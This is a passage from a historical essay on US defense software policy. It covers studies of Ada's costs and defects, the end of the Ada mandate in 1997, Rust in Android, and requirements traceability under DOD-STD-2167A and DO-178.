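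Bailey and colleagues suspected that Ada had prompted improvements that then spread to programmers who never used it. Fred Brooks, a computer scientist quoted by the National Research Council, had similarly predicted in 1986 that Ada would make a substantial difference, mostly because switching to it would lead organizations to train their programmers in modern design. Since NASA's Fortran teams had already gained many of the benefits, and Ada tools for its mainframes were still poor, Bailey and colleagues advised the division not to make Ada compulsory. They thought Ada would have mattered more for programs that were larger or stayed in use longer, as many military programs do.

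That was a preliminary assessment, and the same researchers' final one was more favorable on cost. According to the National Research Council, *Impact of Ada and Object-Oriented Design in the Flight Dynamics Division* (Waligora, Bailey and Stark, 1995) concluded that Ada development cost 40 percent less than Fortran for equivalent functions. Its reasoning was that generics achieved reuse with far fewer statements than Fortran's repeated code. A short summary by the National Radio Astronomy Observatory, which has the same title, attributes the 40 percent to Ada and object-oriented design together. It also reports that object-oriented Fortran increased reuse without lowering costs, which is hard to reconcile with the comparable gains the council described.

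### Industry figures from Reifer and Jones

Donald Reifer, a software consultant, had a proprietary database of 190 recent projects, both military and commercial. His figures for military software, as the National Research Council reprinted them, separate the question of defects from the question of cost:

| Military software | Cost per line: Ada | C | C++ | Defects per 1,000 lines: Ada | C | C++ |
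|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | $75 | $75 | $70 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Information systems | $30 | $25 | $25 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Telecommunications | $60 | $50 | $50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Airborne and space weapons | $150 | $175 | no figure | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ground-based weapons | $80 | $65 | $50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Ada has the fewest defects in every row, but it is cheaper than C only in airborne and space weapons.

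Even this pattern depends on how much a line of code does in each language. Capers Jones, another software analyst, estimated the number of lines needed per function point, a unit of program size based on what the software does for its users. His averages were 71 lines for Ada, 128 for C and 53 for C++. Applied to Reifer's costs for military telecommunications, they give about $4,260 per function point in Ada, $6,400 in C and $2,650 in C++. Measured this way, Ada is cheaper than C rather than more expensive. But Jones's estimates for C ranged from 60 lines to 170. At 60 lines, C would cost $3,000 per function point, less than Ada even at the low end of Ada's range. Jones's averages also conflict with the Verdix records, in which C was no wordier than Ada.

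The same conversion increases Ada's advantage over C in defects but reduces its advantage over C++. In military information systems, Ada and C++ both have about 0.21 defects per function point. In airborne and space weapons, Ada still has clearly fewer, at about 0.02 compared with 0.03 for C++.

In Jones's own data on telecommunications, Ada did better than C but worse than C++. He used data from several companies to compare the cost of a private telephone exchange of 1,500 function points in several languages. C cost $2,966 per function point, Ada $1,760 and C++ $1,180. Delivered defects per function point were in the same order, at 0.29, 0.17 and 0.14.

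The National Research Council noticed that these differences closely matched Jones's averages for the number of lines each language needs. C needed 1.80 times as many lines as Ada, cost 1.69 times as much and had 1.71 times as many defects. The cost per line is between $22 and $25 in all three languages, and the defect densities are also close. His figures may therefore mean only that a program with fewer lines costs less and has fewer defects. They show no advantage per line for Ada, which conflicts with both Reifer and Zeigler. Neither Reifer nor Jones released his data, so the committee could not find out why.

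### Boeing's choice of Ada for the 777

Boeing adopted Ada for its airliners although no government rule required it. Leonard Tripp of Boeing described the experience to the National Research Council in August 1996. The company had begun using airborne software on its 757 and 767 in the late 1970s, in so many languages that standards were hard to apply. In 1985 it set out to choose a preferred language, using criteria that included portability, understandability and precise definitions of how the parts of a program connect. It chose Ada after consulting several key suppliers.

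Boeing buys its airborne software from suppliers, so it had to prepare them as well. Over several years it held joint meetings to evaluate compilers, plan training and compare experiences, and it published a newsletter. It also wrote guidelines that defined a subset of Ada for safety-critical software.

On the 777, suppliers used Ada in 60 percent of the systems and for 70 percent of the lines of code they developed. Most of the other new software was in C. The 777 used considerably fewer languages than Boeing's earlier airplanes. Programmers who knew Ada well and had mature tools became modestly more productive, while others struggled with its complexity and with their compilers. Tripp said that Boeing had not adequately understood the need for retraining. Boeing still planned to keep using Ada, partly because a standard language allowed development tools that would be difficult or impossible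 to build for several languages.

Boeing found no correlation between the language a system was written in and the number of problems found in it. This counts against the claim that Ada reduces defects, especially because Boeing was a satisfied user of Ada. The Aerospace Industries Association had listed the Boeing 777 among the projects on which Ada had a "substantial positive impact", and said its members had benefited from lower error rates.

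Tripp gives no problem counts and does not explain how Boeing allowed for differences in size or difficulty. If each system used a single language, the average Ada system had about one and a half times as many lines as the others. An equal number of problems per system would then mean fewer per line in Ada. Suppliers also had to satisfy DO-178 whichever language they used, and the testing it required may have evened out the results. Boeing's experience is better evidence that a large buyer may want a common language for its own reasons. The mandate still contributed to Boeing's choice of Ada, since the Defense Department had designed the language and paid for some of its early compilers.

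### Better evidence on defects than on cost

The National Research Council judged that it "appears warranted" to conclude that Ada was superior on reliability and defects. It found the evidence too weak to conclude the same about cost, but thought a case could be made for savings in custom software, particularly for weapons that must respond quickly and reliably. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) quoted a stronger finding from the council's draft, that Ada gave the Department of Defense better warfighting software "at a lower life-cycle cost".

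Some of the evidence for savings came from large projects. Software usually costs more per line as a program grows, because more people must coordinate their work. The council cites a 1992 study by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, which found that effort grew roughly in proportion to size on large military projects in Ada, but faster than that on projects in other languages. The difference was clearest above 100,000 instructions, so the NASA simulators may have been too small to show much saving.

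The committee found no data that contradicted its view of Ada's value for weapons, but it had little chance of finding any. Ada's supporters had collected a good deal of data, while the department had nothing comparable on its C and C++ projects. The committee suspected that only the good projects collected or reported figures, and noted that nobody was making an organized effort to promote other languages for weapons. None of the studies it reviewed had gone through rigorous peer review.

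The two teams with the most detailed records thought other things mattered more than the language. Zeigler ranked design, testing, and the skill of programmers and managers above it, and thought language might change costs by a factor of two at most. NASA's researchers found larger effects from reuse and from having programmers read each other's code. According to a standard cost model cited by the National Research Council, a good development process can halve the cost of a 300,000-line program and cut its delivered defects to a fifth, compared with a bad process.

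Verdix, Boeing and NASA had also chosen Ada. Verdix's business depended on it, Boeing spent years preparing its suppliers, and NASA trained its first team intensively. A contractor who used Ada only because the Defense Department required it might have done less to learn it and gained less from it. Reifer's military projects probably included some of these contractors, but his published averages do not separate them from the willing users.

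## The end of the Ada requirement in 1997 and what followed

The National Research Council gathered its figures on Ada because the Defense Department had to decide whether to keep requiring the language. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for computers and communications, had asked for the review. By 1996 the department had far less influence on the software industry than when it created Ada. The council's committee wrote that it was "no longer a dominant player in the software market", although it was arguably still the main customer for critical systems. In the mid-1980s most computer makers had tried to provide an Ada compiler for their machines, but a decade later they tended to leave that to the contractor who needed one. Commercial products could also handle many routine tasks, such as storing data and producing reports, with little new programming.

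### A narrower rule with money behind it

The committee advised the department to keep the requirement for "warfighting" software and drop it for everything else. It identified warfighting software by two tests, whether few commercial products could do the job and whether the job demanded more speed, reliability or resistance to attack than those products offered. Weapon control, electronic warfare, real-time surveillance and battle management counted as warfighting, while logistics, medicine and office work did not. An aircraft carrier has both kinds of software, so the committee applied the tests to each subsystem. Outside warfighting, a project would consider Ada but would not have to justify choosing another language.

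Even in warfighting projects, the rule would cover a subsystem only if it was critical to the mission or longer than 10,000 lines. It would not apply if a ready-made product was better or another language would cost less over the system's life. Where the rule applied, at least 95 percent of the code, rather than all of it, would have to be in Ada. The committee set these thresholds by engineering judgment, considering 3,000 lines too low and 30,000 too high, and admitted that managers might manipulate them.

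The committee compared Ada with other languages on seven criteria and found three advantages compelling for warfighting software. Ada was better for reliable programs that must respond quickly, the department already had people who knew both the language and the weapons, and its network of contractors had the same knowledge. An adversary would have to spend heavily to match that. In the 1970s Fisher had hoped that other industries would adopt the common language, but the committee now treated its concentration in defense as a military asset. The committee thought Ada code was somewhat easier to change, as readable code was supposed to be, but not by enough to justify a requirement.

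The committee also wanted the department to stop choosing a project's language separately from its architecture, budget and schedule. Peer reviewers would examine them all together, as review boards at some commercial firms already did. A project would have to pass this review before its main approval stages. The services' acquisition chiefs would rule on exceptions only for major systems, because many managers had avoided requesting exceptions when they had to ask such senior officials.

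Following this advice would cost about $15 million a year. Of that, $8 million would pay for tools and technology for critical software. Smaller sums would support university courses, connections between Ada and commercial products, and an information service. The committee set aside $1 million for data on projects' languages, costs and defect counts, because the department's existing data were too patchy to guide policy. The committee wrote that the department should drop the requirement if it would not spend a significant amount on Ada. If it kept the requirement without that spending, each project would have to pay for its own tools, and Ada would become a niche language like Jovial.

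To show that the investment would pay for itself, the National Research Council estimated the annual cost of maintaining the Ada code already in weapons:

```
Without the investment:  50 million lines x 8% changed x $40 a line  =  $160 million
With the investment:     $160 million x 0.92 x 0.92                  =  $135 million
```

Each 0.92 represents an 8 percent saving, one from better tools and one from more experienced programmers. Together they would save about $25 million, which exceeds the $15 million cost, but either one alone would save only $12.8 million. The committee had deliberately chosen low figures for the other inputs. If projects changed 11 percent of the code each year at $75 a line, which it considered more typical, the two improvements would save about $63 million, and either one alone would cover the cost.

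This calculation supports spending money on Ada but only indirectly supports requiring it, because all the savings come from code that already existed and that the department would have had to maintain under any policy.

### The case for having no language requirement

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents defense contractors, wanted no language requirement at all. It had praised Ada's effect on its members' projects, including the Boeing 777, but objected to making the language compulsory. It argued that developers could weigh the trade-offs for each system and choose a language, just as they chose computers and ready-made packages. Several department officials told the committee about a wider reform that followed similar reasoning and emphasized a system's required performance over military specifications for building it.

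The committee agreed that many contractors would choose well, but expected others to choose badly without anyone stopping them. The department bought most systems one at a time and compared bids mainly on the cost of development. Reliability and ease of change are harder to quantify, so they counted for less. A contractor could therefore offer something "cheap but fragile", such as immature commercial software for controlling a process, and the department's managers often did not know enough about software to reject it.

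That is a concrete example of the market-failure argument. Requiring Ada addresses the problem only indirectly, since a careless contractor can write fragile software in Ada too, and the committee conceded that the rule was "not a panacea". The proposed engineering review would address it more directly, but it would need reviewers who could recognize a bad design, and the department was short of them.

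The committee also reported that Xerox had compared Ada, C++ and two other languages for large programs built into its equipment. Xerox concluded that Ada was best in features, implementation and cost, but went on writing most of that software in C and C++. The committee believed that many commercial firms chose those languages mainly because the programmers, tools and components were already available. That choice can be sensible for each firm even if all of them would do better by switching to another language together. A mandate could in principle bring about such a switch, but the Defense Department had been trying since 1983 and was no longer a large enough customer to influence the rest of the market sufficiently.

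### Paige's memo and the closing of the Ada office

Paige accepted nearly all of the advice but rejected the recommendation to keep the requirement. Harbaugh (1997), in *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*, posted what appeared to be Paige's e-mails of February 27 to an Ada forum, but warned that he could not vouch for them. In the first, Paige called the study a good one. He proposed ending the requirement everywhere but supporting Ada as the preferred language, particularly for weapons. He thought this would remove a source of resentment, and that an engineering plan for each project would achieve the desired results without a mandate. In the second, sent 12 minutes later, he backed the $15 million. A department spokeswoman confirmed his view of the mandate to Keller, a trade journalist.

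The formal decision came two months later, on April 29, when Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, told the services that they no longer needed waivers to use another language. He described Ada only as "one of the languages considered", no longer as the preferred one. Kempe (1997) reported in *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD* that the change took effect immediately. Projects were to weigh and document factors such as reliability, safety, security, long-term maintenance, staffing and the use of commercial off-the-shelf software.

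| | Rule in 1996 | National Research Council's advice | Paige's memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Ada is compulsory | All software whose maintenance the department directs | Warfighting subsystems that are critical or over 10,000 lines | Nowhere |
| Using another language | Waiver from a senior official | Exception decided within an engineering review | No permission needed, but reasons recorded |
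| Review of the choice | Separate from other reviews | Compulsory before main approval stages | Possible "as appropriate" |
| Annual funding for Ada | Falling from $10 million in 1994 to about zero in 1998 | $15 million | Not mentioned |

The memo also weakened the safeguard meant to replace the Ada requirement. The committee had wanted projects to pass a compulsory review of their engineering plans, but Paige's interim instructions permitted such a review without requiring it.

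People who sold Ada products disagreed about the damage. Ralph Crafts, a sales executive at an Ada company, told Keller that nothing would really change because nobody had enforced the mandate. He also warned of a return to the "software anarchy of the '70s", which is hard to reconcile with his first claim unless the mandate had restrained someone. Robert Dewar of Ada Core Technologies, replying to Harbaugh, thought a mandate limited to weapons might have been worse than none, because it would have suggested that Ada was unsuitable for anything else. He preferred a rule the government had once used for Cobol. The government bought only computers that had an approved Cobol compiler, so programmers could always choose the language but did not have to.

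Others in the same discussion wanted to change contractors' incentives. Dave Wood, a product manager at the Ada company Aonix, proposed giving a 20 percent advantage to bids that used Ada. Larry Kilgallen suggested letting contractors choose any language but making them pay for later maintenance and errors. Ken Garlington, who worked in Lockheed Martin's fighter business, replied that nobody had worked out how to do this. A contractor could hardly be liable for maintenance it was not allowed to perform, or for errors in a system the department had already accepted as correct. He expected the new policy to look successful because purchase costs would fall at once, while the cost of neglected maintenance would be hard to measure.

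The department also withdrew its funding. Hamilton and Pape (2017), in *Ada*, recall well-founded rumors by May 1996 that the Defense Information Systems Agency would stop funding the Ada office's support work. That was before the committee reported and almost a year before the memo. John Hamilton ran the office in the first half of 1997. The department then requested no money for it in the 1998 budget, and the Senate Armed Services Committee pointed out that this contradicted the National Research Council's advice.

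Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* reported that the office, which had an annual budget of about $4 million, was due to close in late September 1998. An association of Ada vendors was to take over its information service and compiler testing. Anthony Valletta, who had been acting in Paige's old post, told Congress that Ada was "a commercial success" and no longer depended on government projects. Hamilton doubted that vendors could settle disputes over compiler tests, and he expected an end to the Ada training that the office had supported for more than 7,000 military personnel.

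### What contractors chose without the rule

The department ended the requirement and the subsidy at almost the same time, so a later decline in Ada use does not isolate the effect of ending the requirement. The large stock of old code and the weak enforcement before 1997 make it harder to compare use before and after the change. The data collection the committee proposed would have helped. Without it, most of the evidence comes from individual programs and the recollections of people who worked on them.

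The best-known case is the F-35 fighter. In April 2000, Dennison (2000) discussed a press release about Lockheed's choice of Ada tools for the aircraft in *Lockheed Martin Chooses Green Hills Ada for Joint Strike Fighter*. After Lockheed won the contract the next year, Riehle (2001) asked in a forum discussion, *Joint Strike Fighter*, whether the plan to use Ada still stood. An engineer working on an older jump jet replied that Lockheed intended to reuse most of its prototype work and write the new code in C++. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2013) reported that by 2013 the aircraft had more than 10 million lines of code, largely in C and C++, along with Ada code from the earlier F-22 fighter.

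Ada survived in some parts of the F-35. Marin Condic, who had worked on the engine control at Pratt & Whitney, told the forum that his team had written it in Ada. He doubted that the company would discard code it had spent years testing. Such persistence is to be expected after any mandate, and it is weak evidence of what an engineer would choose for a new engine.

Lockheed's reasons for choosing C++ are less clear, and the explanations here are guesses and recollections. The forum's members, most of them Ada enthusiasts, suspected that programmers wanted C++ on their résumés, that managers thought C++ programmers easier to hire, or that Lockheed had had trouble with early Ada on the F-22. A Lockheed engineer who preferred Ada blamed managers rather than programmers. Bieber quotes a 2014 exchange in which a former Ada teacher recalled that one of the largest defense contractors had picked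 C++ because it could hire people straight out of college. But the engineer on the older jet said his project easily found Ada programmers and trained anyone who wanted to learn.

Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) restricts programmers to what the company calls a "safer" subset of C++, defined by rules numbered up to 221. Many of the rules come from the motor industry's guidelines for using C in cars. A function may not exceed 200 lines. Programmers may not allocate memory after the program has started up, because repeated allocation can cause unpredictable delays. They may not write bare numbers into the code, so the 500 in the altitude callout would need a name. To break a mandatory rule, a programmer needs approval from two managers, and for the strictest rules must also record the exception in the file itself.

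Many of these rules serve the same goals as Ada's design. They forbid conversions that silently lose information and direct programmers to take full advantage of strict type checking. C++ had also become stricter than the C of the early 1980s. Its compilers reject the call to Check_Height that leaves out a height. They still accept a speed stored as a height if both are ordinary integers under different names, but a programmer can prevent this by defining a separate class for each.

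Readability and traceability can conflict under one of the rules. Lockheed asked for a comment explaining the purpose of every line, but barred comments that refer to sources outside the file, such as a paragraph in another document, so that nobody would have to edit a file when only the other document had changed. An "R12" note beside the callout would seem to break this rule, so the link to the requirement would have to be kept elsewhere.

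Lockheed's standards show that a contractor may impose strict rules on itself after a mandate ends, but not that the result was as good as Ada. *Software Safety, and Related Language Considerations*, a 2011 talk by Jim Rogers, contends that safety subsets of C and C++, including Lockheed's, try to match the safety of full Ada and generally fail. Rogers was speaking to Ada users, and he argued from language features rather than defect counts. There is also no good evidence that C++ caused the F-35's well-known delays. *Military & Aerospace Electronics* attributed some of them to the volume of software, which would have been large in any language.

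Rogers also reported that C and C++ had become the most popular languages for safety-critical work. According to the abstract of *Safety-Critical Software Development in C++* (2020), engineers had traditionally used C or Ada for such systems and had started using C++ more recently.

Some organizations moved toward Ada without any requirement. SPARK, the most demanding version, is a subset of Ada that leaves out features that are hard to analyze. Tools can then prove, before the program runs, that certain errors, such as a height outside its declared range, cannot occur on any input. In 2019 AdaCore, which sells the tools, announced that the chip maker NVIDIA would use Ada and SPARK for some of its security-critical firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, though no defense contract obliged it to. NVIDIA's choice suggests that a commercial firm will pay for an unusual language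 if the cost of a fault is high enough, but one company's firmware is a very small part of the market.

### Memory-safe languages and Android

The US government has recently started recommending languages again, for a narrower reason than in the 1970s. The aim is to prevent memory errors, in which a program reads or changes memory that it should not touch. Suppose a programmer adds a list of recent heights to the callout in C:

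```
int heights[10];       /* ten readings, numbered 0 to 9 */
heights[10] = 495;     /* an eleventh reading */
```

A C compiler will usually accept code that writes past the end of an array, perhaps with a warning, and the program may then overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who can control such a mistake may be able to take over the machine. Programs in Ada and the newer language Rust normally check the position first and stop or raise an error if it is out of range. The Rust compiler also rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, a mistake that Ada's ordinary checks can miss.

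In February 2024 the White House urged developers to use memory-safe languages and avoid C and C++. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, replied that the government's writers seemed "oblivious of the strengths of contemporary C++", according to Slashdot's *C++ Creator Rebuts White House Warning*, though he credited them with recognizing that a language is only one part of a developer's tools. That October the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI asked companies that make software for critical infrastructure to publish, by the start of 2026, plans for removing memory errors. Both documents were advisory, so companies needed no equivalent of an Ada waiver to ignore them.

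Several years earlier, Google had begun writing more of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. The share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

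The number of memory vulnerabilities in Android fell along with their share, so the falling share was not only due to other vulnerabilities becoming more common. Android had 223 memory vulnerabilities in 2019, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Google projected 36 for 2024. Google thought its work to make the remaining C and C++ code safer might have contributed to the decline.

Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code over the years. The ratio is imprecise because it depends on a single bug, and people have had longer to find faults in the older code, as they had with the C code at Verdix. But even if ten more such bugs were hidden in the Rust code,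 its density would be 2.2 per million lines, still about 450 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

The one bug was in Rust code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot fully check, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Like Ada's explicit conversion of a speed into a height, the marking shows reviewers where to look hardest, though it does not make the code correct.

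Rust also seems to have saved work, which had been difficult to establish in the Ada studies. For changes of similar size, Google's programmers needed about 20 percent fewer revisions in Rust than in C++, and the Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review. Programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Many of them worked in both languages, which makes it less likely that the Rust teams were simply better. But Google did not assign the work at random, and programmers may have used Rust more for new components that were easier to build cleanly.

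Google's experience weakens the claim that a market will never adopt a safer language unless required to, but Google was in an unusually good position to benefit. It writes much of Android's code and maintains it for years, so it recovers the time spent learning Rust through fewer repairs. It could also measure the result, because companies routinely count and publish their security vulnerabilities. A defense contractor in 1990 often had neither advantage, because the department paid for later maintenance and almost nobody collected comparable figures on defects.

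The change also came late. Ada had checked array bounds since the 1980s, yet memory errors still caused most of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Phone buyers could not inspect the code and demand something better. A rule might have brought the change sooner, but before Rust existed it would have had to name a different language, with fewer programmers and tools available.

By adopting Rust, Google gained a property that a compiler can check automatically. A Rust program can still be as hard to trace as one in C, because a compiler cannot do the same for traceability.

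## Trace tables in defense contracts: DOD-STD-2167A

In February 1988, while the Ada requirement was in force, the Defense Department published *DOD-STD-2167A*, a standard for developing military software. Contractors could choose their own development methods, but they had to produce documents that recorded, among other things, which requirements each part of the software served. They usually delivered these traceability records as tables.

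### What contractors had to trace

The standard divided software into items, which were programs that the government managed as single products; components, which were distinct parts of an item; and units, which were pieces that could be tested separately. Contractors had to trace the requirements in the system specification to the items, components and units that would meet them. They also had to trace the units to the more detailed software requirements, including those for connections to other equipment. For each formal test case, they had to list the software requirements it satisfied, wholly or in part.

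If the altitude callout had been part of a military contract, its entries might have looked like this:

| System specification | Item | Component | Unit | Software requirement | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 3.7.2, altitude callouts | Terrain warning | Callouts | Check_Height | R12 | T41: 510 feet, then 490 (voice plays) |
| | | | | | T42: 490 feet, then 510 (silence) |

In practice, the links to tests went into a separate document. The links to the design stop at the unit, so they would not change if a programmer added the line that silences the voice until the aircraft has climbed past 600 feet. The addition might have been caught under another rule, which required people who had not written a document to evaluate it. Under the traceability criterion, they had to check that "no untraceable material has been introduced" since the previous document. An evaluator who found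 the 600-foot rule in the design but not in the requirements would have had grounds to object.

The standard also covered readability to some extent. Contractors had to write down and follow conventions for naming, layout, comments and the size of blocks of code, whatever programming language they used.

Harrington and Rondeau (1993) pointed out in *An Investigation of Requirements Traceability to Support Systems Development* that the Department of Defense required tracing without defining the kinds of information a link should contain. A contractor could record why a unit served a requirement, or just list their two identification numbers side by side.

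### Enforcement by the customer

The standard applied only as far as a contract specified, and program managers were supposed to delete any requirements that were not worth their cost. Officially, it was required only for mission-critical software, but according to a 1991 book that Harrington and Rondeau cite, most large defense contractors used it for all their software, even programs they funded themselves.

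The program office, which ran the purchase for the government, could reject the work at several points. It approved the test plan and the contractor's development plan, which the contractor then had to follow. It also decided whether the software requirements were acceptable. Auditors then examined the finished software and its documents before the government accepted the product specification as the official description.

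A program office could therefore hold up acceptance over a poor trace table, but it needed the weapon and had a budget and a schedule to meet. It could also have left tracing out of the contract. The FAA, by contrast, is not waiting for delivery of the equipment it approves, and it can keep that equipment out of service whatever the manufacturer and the airline have agreed.

Some contractors treated tracing as negotiable. Ramesh (1998), in *Factors Influencing Requirements Traceability Practice*, found that in organizations that traced only because they had to, the work tended to slip to the end of the project and was among the first things cut when money ran short.

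### Too much paper, in too fixed an order

The standard listed 18 kinds of document that a contract could require, from the development plan to the user's manual. Contractors also had to trace the department's statements of requirements, which could run to thousands of pages. Harrington and Rondeau found that the Navy's statements, written mostly in ordinary English, were often ambiguous. A trace table can link an ambiguous requirement to a unit and a test even if no one has settled what the requirement means.

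Critics also complained that the standard forced projects through a fixed sequence of phases. The standard listed eight activities, from analyzing the system's requirements to testing the whole system, but it allowed contractors to overlap and repeat them and named rapid prototyping as an acceptable method. The formal reviews, however, encouraged a fixed order. Contractors presented the requirements at one review, the preliminary design at the next and the detailed design at a third, with documents due for each. A team that wanted to build a rough version first to learn what the requirements should be had to fit that work around the reviews. The Department of Defense later conceded part of the criticism when, in the foreword to the standard's successor, *MIL-STD-498*, it listed better compatibility with incremental development among the improvements.

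### Changing maintainers, and the A-10

The main argument for all this paperwork was that it would let the government give maintenance to someone else. Under the Department of Defense's rules, a contractor had to deliver code that others could rebuild and maintain with tools that were commercially available, owned by the government or delivered under the contract. The contractor also had to plan the handover and install the software at the maintenance site. With a good trace table, the new maintainers could look up which units and tests a changed requirement would affect.

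*A Study on Current Practices of Requirements Traceability in Systems Development* (Powers and Stubbs, 1993) describes a visit to an Air Force software branch that was rewriting the A-10 attack aircraft's flight program, moving it from Jovial to Ada. The new program had about 75,000 lines and more than 3,000 requirements. The old one had very little documentation and no detailed tracing, so the staff had to work out its requirements by reading the code line by line. The branch hired back engineers from the original project for about $150,000, but still estimated that ten employees each lost more than six months of productive work. Powers and Stubbs thought that tracing the original program would have saved most of this effort.

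Tracing the new program was also expensive. The branch budgeted twice the normal cost of documentation for a project of that size, and the actual cost was far higher. Its managers expected to recover the money through cheaper maintenance, but the project had not reached testing when the study was done. Powers and Stubbs had also looked for an unusually committed organization, passing over several candidates that were tracing only to satisfy the standard. The case is therefore better evidence of the cost of missing records than of whether tracing pays for itself.

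A new maintainer also needs the right to use the records. Powers and Stubbs wanted contractors to hand over their engineers' notebooks, which explained why the software was designed as it was, but noted it was unclear who owned that reasoning. The weapon programs that GAO audited in 2025 still struggled with the same kind of problem.

### Useful tracing and tracing to comply

The best-known study of how organizations actually traced their software is by Ramesh and Jarke (2001), who used focus groups and interviews in 26 organizations. They divided the organizations into "low-end" users, who traced because a customer or a standard required it, and "high-end" users, who treated tracing as part of good engineering. Ramesh's 1998 article, which also covers 26 organizations, describes the two groups:

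| | Low-end users | High-end users |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 9 | 17 |
| Typical system | About 1,000 requirements | About 10,000 requirements |
| Experience with tracing | Up to 2 years | 5 to 10 years |
| Who records the links | Often outside contractors | The developers |
| When | When the documents are due | During development |
| What they record | Links from requirements to parts and tests | Also the sources of requirements and the reasons for decisions |
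| How much they trace | Every requirement, in the same way | Critical requirements in more detail |

The low-end users' tables were often obsolete by the time the customer received them, because nobody had updated them as the software changed. A maintainer who trusts an obsolete table is worse off than one who has no table. Keeping links current takes continuing work, and *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on industrial experience, criticizes academic research for praising traceability without accounting for that work.

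Successful organizations gave their engineers reasons to record traceability links. They scheduled time for it and brought the people who recorded the links together with those who would use them. Ramesh found that engineers otherwise feared that writing down what they knew would make them easier to replace, or that managers would use the records against them. One organization made a whole group responsible for each design decision so that no individual would be blamed, and the A-10 branch did much the same.

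High-end users may have traced better because they needed to or had learned how, rather than because they had a better attitude. They typically had systems ten times as large and several more years of practice. The shares of the two groups are unreliable. Powers and Stubbs, whose thesis Ramesh supervised, also studied 26 organizations, but found that more than half were low-end users. They picked their participants from the customer lists of companies that sold tracing tools, which probably left out many organizations that barely traced at all.

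The mandate appears to have had its clearest effect where tracing was least useful. One participant from a low-end organization told Ramesh that people do no tracing unless they are paid to. High-end managers saw benefits in tracing even when the customer did not ask for it, because it helped them estimate costs and reuse work on similar systems, but some of them may have started tracing because of the mandate. Powers and Stubbs credited the standard with spreading tracing through much of the industry and increasing demand for software tools to support it.

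The department's spending on tracing is often put at about 4 percent, but it is unclear what the 4 percent is a share of. The University of Maryland's *Tutorial on Traceability* (2001), based partly on Ramesh's research, gives it as 4 percent of the department's information technology costs. The figure dates back at least to the 1993 thesis, where the abstract gives it as 4 percent of the life-cycle cost of large systems and the conclusion gives it as 4 percent of their development cost. Neither passage explains the calculation. For a system that cost $20 million to develop and another $80 million to maintain, tracing would cost $4 million if the figure is a share of life-cycle cost and $800,000 if it is a share of development cost.

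### Perry's order and the end of the military standard

By 1994 the Department of Defense had been trying to rely less on military specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest success, according to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994). On June 29 of that year, Defense Secretary William Perry made a much more forceful attempt in a memorandum, the department's *Specifications & Standards* (1994). He told the services to describe the performance they wanted from a new system instead of how to build it. If that was impractical, they were to use a nongovernment standard, and they could cite a military standard only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". Standards for management and manufacturing became guidance, and Perry also ordered the services to reduce direct oversight of contractors.

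Perry wanted to lower costs and gain access to commercial technology, which was advancing quickly. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the reform covered more than 30,000 specifications and that the department expected to save nearly $1 billion a year. That estimate covered all kinds of purchases, so it does not show how much the software standard cost.

The order reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring managers to obtain a waiver to impose the department's standards. For a while, they also still needed a waiver to avoid using Ada, the department's programming language, as the department confirmed in a memorandum that Bassman posted online.

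The department replaced DOD-STD-2167A that December with MIL-STD-498, which combined it with a separate standard for information systems. According to PPI's *MIL-STD-498*, a reference page from a company that trains systems engineers, the department approved the new standard only for interim use. MIL-STD-498 gave contractors more freedom in preparing documents but kept the tracing. The department's instructions for writing software requirements, in *Data Item Description*, called for each requirement to have a unique identifier, such as R12, so that people could trace and test it.

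The department canceled MIL-STD-498 on May 27, 1998, less than three and a half years after issuing it and about a year after ending the Ada requirement. The cancellation notice, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-498 (Notice 1)* (1998), refers readers to IEEE/EIA 12207, an industry standard for the processes of developing and maintaining software.

The reform left some gaps, and in 2015 the journal of the Defense Standardization Program, the office that manages the department's standards, described how industry bodies had written new standards to fill them. One sets out what defense contractors must do to track versions and approved changes, and IEEE had produced two others. Defense contracts now rely largely on industry standards like these and on requirements the program office adds itself. The program office can still demand a table that links every requirement to its code and tests, but no current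 military software standard supplies the wording, so someone in the office has to know enough to ask for the table.

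## How DO-178 ties aircraft code to requirements

The Defense Department got trace tables only when a program office put them in the contract and then insisted on them. Civil aviation regulators expect traceability from every manufacturer whose aircraft depends on software, and they can withhold approval until they see it. DO-178, published by the US standards organization RTCA, sets out what they expect. RTCA's European partner, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12.

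*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes four editions of DO-178. The first appeared in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. DO-178B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite that introduced the present software levels and a table of objectives for each. DO-178C, published in December 2011, mainly corrected and clarified DO-178B. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), the committee wanted to improve the standard "without raising the bar" for compliance.

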